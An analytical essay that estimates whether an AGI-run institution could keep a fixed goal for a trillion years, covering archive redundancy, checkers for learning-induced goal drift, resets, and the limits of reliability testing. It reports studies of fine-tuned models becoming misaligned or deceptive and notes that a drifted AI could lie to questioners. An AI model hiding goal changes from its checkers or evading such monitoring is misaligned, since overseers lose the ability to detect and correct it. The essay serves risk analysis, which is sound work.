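Suppose an institution's AI has one learning episode a day, such as a round of training or a day's worth of new reports. Each episode has some chance of causing a harmful shift in the AI's goal. A checker then examines the AI and restores an earlier version if it finds such a shift. If every missed shift is permanent, the chance that an episode causes a shift multiplied by the chance that the checker misses it must stay below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

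| Chance of a harmful shift per episode | Harmful shifts in a trillion years | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 365 million | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in a billion | 365,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

If one episode in a thousand causes a harmful shift, the checker can miss only about 3 in 100 trillion harmful shifts. To confirm this with 95% confidence, testers would have to show it about 10¹⁴ harmful shifts and see it catch them all. At a million tests a day, this would take about 300,000 years, and the test shifts would have to resemble those that real learning causes.

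Current checks fall far short of this. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, a widely used set of eight questions found no misalignment, on average, after training on two of the 13 datasets, but fuller tests found more discrimination after one and more deception after the other. Models with the same overall score could also behave quite differently, and 68% of such pairs differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behavior.

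An institution could use several checkers. If each of 11 checkers independently missed 5% of shifts, all 11 would miss only about 5 shifts in 10¹⁵, which is within the limit for one shift per thousand episodes. But identical copies of one original would not be independent, because the same change could fool them all.

A nightly reset could undo many missed shifts before they did lasting damage, as it could with everyday mistakes, so assuming that every missed shift is permanent is also too pessimistic. If only one missed shift in a million has a lasting effect, the acceptable miss rate rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, and six independent checkers with a 5% miss rate would be enough. Limiting what a changed system can permanently affect may therefore be more practical than building a near-perfect checker.

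### Restoring a tested state

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the institution reset its AI systems often. A system that handles short, routine tasks could return to a tested state after each one. It would have less time to drift, and the testers would only have to consider short inputs.

For research and engineering, which need longer experience, the paper suggests finding the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a particular skill, then testing the changed system thoroughly. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject would supervise the changed system's work and approve each new insight or design.

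Schreiber and Goldstein provide some evidence that a model can keep a new skill without the harmful side effects. They saved each model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, this version had at least 90% of the skill. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became worse. In a similar test with medical training, stopping early avoided a general tendency toward untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

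Stopping training early usually leaves a model slightly less skilled. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would make a model better aligned while fitting the training data equally well, and found no strong examples. An institution could easily accept this small loss of skill, but "no significant misalignment" is a weak standard over a trillion years. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 answers from each model, so they would almost certainly have missed one extra harmful answer in 10,000.

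A reset also restores only the system. Its replacement usually needs some record of what has happened, and the newer agents tested by Menon and colleagues often picked up drift from such a record. The institution could pass on the facts and leave out the previous system's reasoning and decisions, but on a long project the replacement needs to know those decisions too.

### What an unchanged original can judge

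Shulman's reply to Ellen and MacAskill's plan to reload the founding AGI both depend on an original that can recognize drift in its successors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes three signs to look for:

- The successor's wishes clearly contradict the stated goal.
- The original hears a short, accurate summary of the successor's views and is confident that the successor has broken a rule that should never be broken.
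- The successor's verdict depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Questioning the successor may reveal some of these signs. Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals at the end of each run, and the answers closely matched the measured drift. This suggests that questioning could help detect accidental drift, but an AI that wanted to hide a change could lie.

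To find the third sign, the institution could start many copies of the original and give each one the evidence in a different order. The copies could then compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. Ten arguments can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways and 20 in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the institution could try only a sample of orders in complicated cases. If 1% of orders changed the verdict, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. But if an argument changed every copy's mind in the same way, the copies would all agree and the test would miss the change.

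The order of events affects some current models. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to make minimizing emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. A version of the same Claude model that reasoned at length before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

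An original AGI also has to understand what it is judging. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and its founders never imagined that people could copy themselves. A million years later, someone makes 10,000 digital copies of themselves and claims 10,000 votes. The original can't rule on this without learning how copying works, whether the copies live separate lives, and what has happened in earlier elections. A briefing that starts with the copies' individual lives may lead to a different verdict from one that starts with the risk of a rigged election. Neither verdict would necessarily be a sign of drift, because the founders' goal may not settle the question.

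An original that learns almost nothing stays close to its tested state, but it depends on summaries from the systems it is supposed to check. If it studies the new world for years, it can judge for itself, but by then it has gone through much of the learning that caused the concern. The paper suggests giving the original only the information it needs for each case, though after a million years of change that could still be a lot.

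The original can be useful without understanding everything. It could probably recognize that a successor had abolished elections, even if it couldn't follow the successor's economic policy. The paper makes a similar point about supervisors, which may be unable to assess every action but could still prevent catastrophic ones. This kind of check protects simple prohibitions better than complex goals, and works best when a violation looks much the same in every era.

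### Avoiding difficult inputs and stopping inquiry

Some information might cause drift however the institution presented it. The paper suggests that the institution could then stop considering the matter and choose a default option that is "suboptimal but definitely non-catastrophic". It could then build weak AI systems to recognize the information and keep it from its other AI systems. These filters would also need a very low miss rate. Rivals who learned what the filters blocked could use this to hide information from the institution or force it to choose the default.

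A more extreme remedy is for the institution to stop investigating unnecessary philosophical ideas and, where it has the power, to stop everyone else from doing so. A goal that would turn out to be incoherent on reflection could then survive because nobody reflected on it. The authors also consider the possibility that all institutions that inquire freely would eventually behave in much the same way. If so, a wide variety of goals could survive only among institutions that restricted inquiry. The authors hope that few would do so.

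The most extreme remedy is to stop technological and social change altogether. If nothing new ever happened, the AI systems would have little to learn, and the founders could test their responses to most situations in advance. The paper's overall assessment is that an institution could "more likely than not" practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. That may be a reasonable judgment about feasibility, but it falls far short of showing that the daily risk would be below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

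Stagnation has practical drawbacks as well as moral ones. The institution would have to enforce it on everybody within reach, and would be less able to fix defects that its founders had not discovered. Stagnation also could not prevent all change. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in 1 to 2 billion years, and the Sun is likely to consume the planet in 7 to 8 billion. AI systems might outlast complex life, but an institution that stopped developing technology before it could leave Earth would still last less than 1% of a trillion years. It could settle other star systems before stopping development, but its AI systems would have to learn a great deal during the expansion, when their circumstances would be changing most.

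## Estimating the total risk and how far to believe the estimate

An archive loses its data only if every copy fails, so redundancy multiplies the small probabilities of each copy failing. The probabilities of the different kinds of failure that threaten an institution's goal add up instead, because any one of them can cause the institution to lose it.

### Adding the separate risks

The chance that at least one kind of failure happens within a trillion years is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The sum can be too high because it counts some events twice, such as a faulty update that destroys some sites and corrupts the reference copy at others. The true chance is also at least as high as the largest single probability. With six kinds of failure, it therefore lies between the largest probability and six times that figure, so the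 estimate depends mainly on the most likely kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | Risk over a trillion years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit flips in a petabyte (seven copies, daily repair) | 5 × 10⁻¹² | Calculated, if flips are independent |
| Loss of all six sites on the same day | 0.04% | Calculated, if sites fail independently |
| A shared cause that destroys every site | Almost certain, if one site failure in a million has such a cause | Illustrative |
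| Corrupted correction | Almost certain, if someone proposes a bad change to the reference copy every century and one in a billion passes review | Illustrative |
| An irreversible wrong decision | Unknown | Nobody can estimate it |
| A lasting goal change caused by learning | Unknown | Nobody can estimate it |

Nearly all of the calculated risk comes from the sites. Replacing the seven copies with the standard Reed–Solomon code would reduce the first entry to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ but lower the sum of the two calculated entries by only one part in 70 million.

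The illustrative entries depend on numbers that nobody has measured. If one site failure in 10¹⁵ had a shared cause, instead of one in a million, the third entry would fall from near certainty to 0.04%. If one bad change in 10 trillion passed review, the fourth would fall to 0.1%. Founders who believed both figures would have used less than 0.2 percentage points of their 1% risk limit, leaving about 0.8 points for the last two rows.

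Those rows have no number because no institution of this kind has a record to extrapolate from. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader described one failure that an estimate would have to cover. In the example, a civilization has fixed the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. The argument seems sound only because the civilization's AIs share a flaw in reasoning, and the design actually produces something other than pleasure. The reader doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch all such arguments.

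One of the paper's authors broadly agreed that a civilization that keeps thinking about its values can't take the correctness of its thinking for granted, but their best guess was that competent civilizations aiming for correctness would probably succeed. To turn that guess into a probability, we would need to know how many such flaws there are and how often the AIs would come across an argument that exploits one.

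### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even the calculated entries are correct only if the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the failure and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

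A risk report usually gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of failure if its argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The effect is much greater for the Reed–Solomon estimate. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the data have a 10% chance of being lost in that case, the total risk is

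0.999 × 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁴.

The first term makes no practical difference. Even if it were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000. Physicists have quoted similarly tiny risks for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper objects that this estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

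A risk of 1 in 10,000 is well within the founders' 1% limit, so doubt about the model does not by itself refute the claim about storage. But the 10% figure may be too low, since it corresponds to an overlooked danger that strikes about once in 9.5 trillion years. A danger that struck once in a billion years would almost certainly destroy the data within a trillion, and the total risk would rise to 0.1%, the chance that the model is wrong. Over a million years, the same danger would have only a 0.1% chance of striking, so the total risk would be one in a million. Claims about shorter periods are therefore much less sensitive to what the model leaves out.

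The 0.1% figure is also uncertain, but some evidence exists on how often scientific work contains mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Longer arguments also have more steps that could contain a mistake. One safety argument for an earlier accelerator had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one.

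Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
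- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

In the storage estimate, the model is more likely to be wrong than the theory or the calculation. The mathematics of error-correcting codes is well established, and other people can check the arithmetic. But the model assumes that bits fail independently and that uncorrupted machinery repairs them every day for a trillion years. The evidence on shared defects and corrupted repair gives good reason to doubt both assumptions, so a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong seems low.

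Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong raises an extremely low risk estimate and lowers an extremely high one, because almost any alternative is less extreme. In the table's third row, the institution has practically no chance of lasting a trillion years. But suppose there is a 1% chance that this model is wrong, perhaps because the institution learns to prevent shared failures, and a 10% chance of survival if it is. The institution then has about a 0.1% chance of lasting that long. Critics should therefore be as cautious about a calculated certainty of failure as proponents should be about the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶.

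A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not depend on the first. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would quickly evaporate.
2. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by natural cosmic rays would then have already destroyed dense stars.
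3. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of those stars would still show that they grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

The founders could likewise combine repaired digital copies with unconnected glass plates. If the argument for the plates has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the argument for the codes, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 100,000. But that figure holds only if the two arguments really are independent, and both would fail if nobody remained to read the plates.

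Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. In their example, a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, and there is a 90% chance that people should take that estimate at face value. The remaining 10% would still raise the risk to about one in 10 million.

### Why testing cannot supply the missing numbers

To limit the risk over a trillion years to 1%, the institution needs a constant failure rate of no more than 10⁻¹⁴ per year. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for shared causes, testers would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ failure-free years to confirm this with 95% confidence. They would have to test the whole institution, including its repair machinery and its AI systems, and even a million copies running side by side would take 300 million years.

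Engineers met the same problem with much easier targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single test computer would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 computers, the first failure would take about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The institution's target is about 90 million times as strict, with a failure rate of roughly 10⁻¹⁸ per hour instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

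Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed bugs. In one case, the trend implied that the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect record can show. Suppose a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, its failure rate is constant but unknown, and the observer has no other evidence about it. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* is then

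*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A record without failure therefore gives only a 50% chance of lasting the same length of time again. After a thousand years without failure, the institution would have about a one in a billion chance of lasting another trillion years. For a 99% chance, it would need a record of 99 trillion years without failure.

Founders who know how the system works can include that knowledge in their estimate. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's full formula, prior knowledge counts as extra years of failure-free operation. But for the founders to reach 99% confidence after a short test, their knowledge would have to count as almost 99 trillion years, so nearly all their confidence would come from what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that might justify such confidence, including a developer's good record, redundancy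 and formal proofs. They concluded that combining these helps, but not enough for the strictest targets.

Simulation can make testing much faster, particularly for rare decisions. Suppose the institution considers changing its reference copy once a century, so each decision can have at most a one in a trillion chance of going wrong. Confirming this rate would take about 3 trillion simulated decisions without an error, or about 35 days at a million decisions a second.

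In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. But they point out that confidence then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. For the institution, the simulated cases would also have to resemble the real ones over the next trillion years. If there were a 1% chance that the simulated cases missed an important kind of case, running more of them would not reduce that chance.

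The 2011 paper also describes a kind of evidence that suits long-lived systems better. Engineers can estimate the probability that a program contains no faults at all, rather than how often it fails. If there is a 99% chance that a checksum program is perfect in this sense, there is at least a 99% chance that a fault in it will never cause a failure, whether it runs for a year or a trillion years. Establishing a 99% chance of perfection may be feasible for a small program that never changes, whereas it is not feasible to show a failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per day by testing.

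A similar argument applies to AIs that rewrite themselves. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that an AI making a billion successive changes to itself is bound to go wrong unless it proves them correct, because each change has its own chance of failure. With proofs, it has some chance of never going wrong. "Bound to" is too strong if the chance of failure per change is tiny. If that chance were one in a trillion, a billion changes would carry only a 0.1% risk. But nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching the AI, so a proof would be very valuable.

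Tomasik doubts that proofs of this kind are feasible for learning systems that are hard to interpret, and suspects a basic tradeoff between how much a system can learn and how much anyone can prove about it. A proof also applies to a formal description of a system, and the real system may differ from that description. The perfection argument is therefore most useful for the storage and checking software, and least useful for the last two rows of the table.

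### Risks that fall over time

A constant failure rate may be too pessimistic, since *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that an institution would become more stable over time. The institution could start without all the technology it would need, or even a final decision about what to lock in. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure the next 40.

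If the first period lasts a decade and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 37 periods are enough to cover a trillion years. With a 1% risk of failure in each period, the institution would have about a 69% chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk below 1%, each period's risk would have to be below about 0.027%. If the risk instead halved from one period to the next, the institution could start with a 0.5% risk in the first decade and still keep the total below 1%.

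Sandberg and Armstrong analyze a risk that falls as *k*/*t*^α, where *k* is the starting risk and α determines how fast it falls. The total risk over all future time is finite only if α is greater than 1. The table applies this formula to an institution whose risk starts at 0.1% per year. The middle column shows the sum of the yearly risks from year 1 to year 1 trillion. For the first two rows, this sum is the expected number of failures if the institution could recover from each one.

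| How the yearly risk falls | Total of the yearly risks | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 1 billion | Practically certain |
| In proportion to 1/√*t* | 2,000 | Practically certain |
| In proportion to 1/*t* | 0.028 | 2.8% |
| In proportion to 1/*t*² | 0.0016 | 0.16% |

A risk that falls as 1/*t* guarantees eventual failure because the total risk grows without bound, but the total is still small after a trillion years. An institution that became safer at this rate would come close to the founders' limit, and one that started with a risk of 0.03% per year would meet it.

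It is harder to say whether the risk would fall fast enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control program whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The failure rate therefore fell roughly as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the total testing time, which is far too slow. Improvement slows because common faults appear early and rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

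One program is weak evidence about an institution run by AGI, which could look for faults through analysis and simulation instead of waiting for them to appear. If its software stopped changing, the institution might also eliminate some kinds of fault entirely, reducing the risk from them to zero. But fixing a fault can introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software improvement ignore this.

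Even if the risk falls over time, the institution would still have to become extremely reliable. If all 37 periods carried the same 0.027% risk, the daily risk could be about 7 × 10⁻⁸ in the first decade, but would have to average about 10⁻¹⁸ in the last period, which is 690 billion years long. The founders could start with a less reliable institution, but their successors would eventually have to reach that level.

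### What proponents and critics believe

Finnveden and coauthors are much less confident about the trillion-year institution than the storage figures might suggest. *AGI and Lock-in* calls the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid", but is less sure about aligning AI systems and keeping their goals stable. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but accept that they have not identified and ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because that would not require any economic or technological progress.

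They say that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside alien civilizations. They also say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that it is feasible. These figures are estimates of whether people *could* build an institution with a high chance of lasting, not of how likely it is to fail once built or whether anybody will try.

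The formula from Ord and colleagues can combine the two kinds of probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that trillion-year stability is feasible, and that a well-built institution would have a 99% chance of lasting if it is and almost no chance if it isn't. An attempt would then have about a 50% chance of success, or about 20% if the chance of feasibility were only 20%. The risk of failure would be at least 50 times the 1% limit in both cases, although either chance of success would be remarkable for an institution meant to last 70 times the present age of the universe.

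Karnofsky's series of essays argues that this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky lists lock-in as one of the argument's two weakest points and is "far from confident" in the reasoning behind it. The main doubt is whether competition between societies would end. It might if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, it could still have a predictable result, with the most ambitious and aggressive beings spreading through most of the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks most of the case for this century's importance would hold without lock-in.

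The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software can last indefinitely too, but it "consistently rots". Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate, protected module. He also finds it easy to imagine many immortal powers competing, and doubts that one AI would improve quickly enough to take over the world.

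The comparison with firms and nations is not decisive, because they can't reload their founders from a backup. The point about software is harder to dismiss, because even an unaltered program can stop working properly when the institution moves it to new hardware. Tomasik quotes another argument from Hanson. If designers manage to protect AIs' values, each AI might drift much less, but competition would still change which values had the most influence. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this problem by assuming that one institution already dominates, so the disagreement is largely about whether that assumption is realistic.

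Tomasik also leans toward thinking that preserving goals is hard, partly because a future AGI may be a society of interacting parts with no single goal to protect. But Tomasik also suggests that a civilization might drift for a long time and then reach a state that keeps its goals fixed, just as a golf ball that rolls around for long enough may fall into a hole and stay there. By then, those goals could be very different from anything people value today.

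### Alien civilizations and unknown physics

The table of risks covers only failures within the institution and its archive. *AGI and Lock-in* considers alien civilizations the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise locked-in future, because they could be more powerful than the institution at first contact. Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth's civilization to face such rivals in roughly a billion years, which is 0.1% of a trillion. The paper also puts first contact billions of years away, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Hanson and the paper therefore largely agree about the timing, and contact is unlikely to matter for a claim about a few million years.

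The outcome of alien contact would depend on whether territory in space is easier to defend or to attack. If nobody could threaten a settled region, the institution could keep its goal there. The danger should also end in about 150 billion years, when the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its whole group of galaxies by then would never meet another outside rival, so almost all the risk of alien contact falls in the first 15% of the trillion years.

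Unknown physics has no such cutoff. Finnveden and coauthors note that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, and say they are not very confident about what will happen in the next trillion. As far as they know, standard cosmology predicts no event that would disrupt the whole universe in that time. The universe has gone 13.8 billion years without such an event, but that record is weak evidence by itself. For an observer who knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1.4% chance of another trillion years without one. Physicists know much more than that observer, so the real chance should be much higher, but the extra confidence comes from their theories rather than the record.

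Even the record of survival may be misleading, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived, however rare that is. Ord and colleagues explain that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this flaw in the safety case for an accelerator that had already been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw by using the date at which the Earth formed, and still found a risk from accelerators of less than 10⁻¹² per year. That limit is reassuring for a single year, but a natural danger with a constant risk that high would have about a 63% chance of striking within a trillion years.
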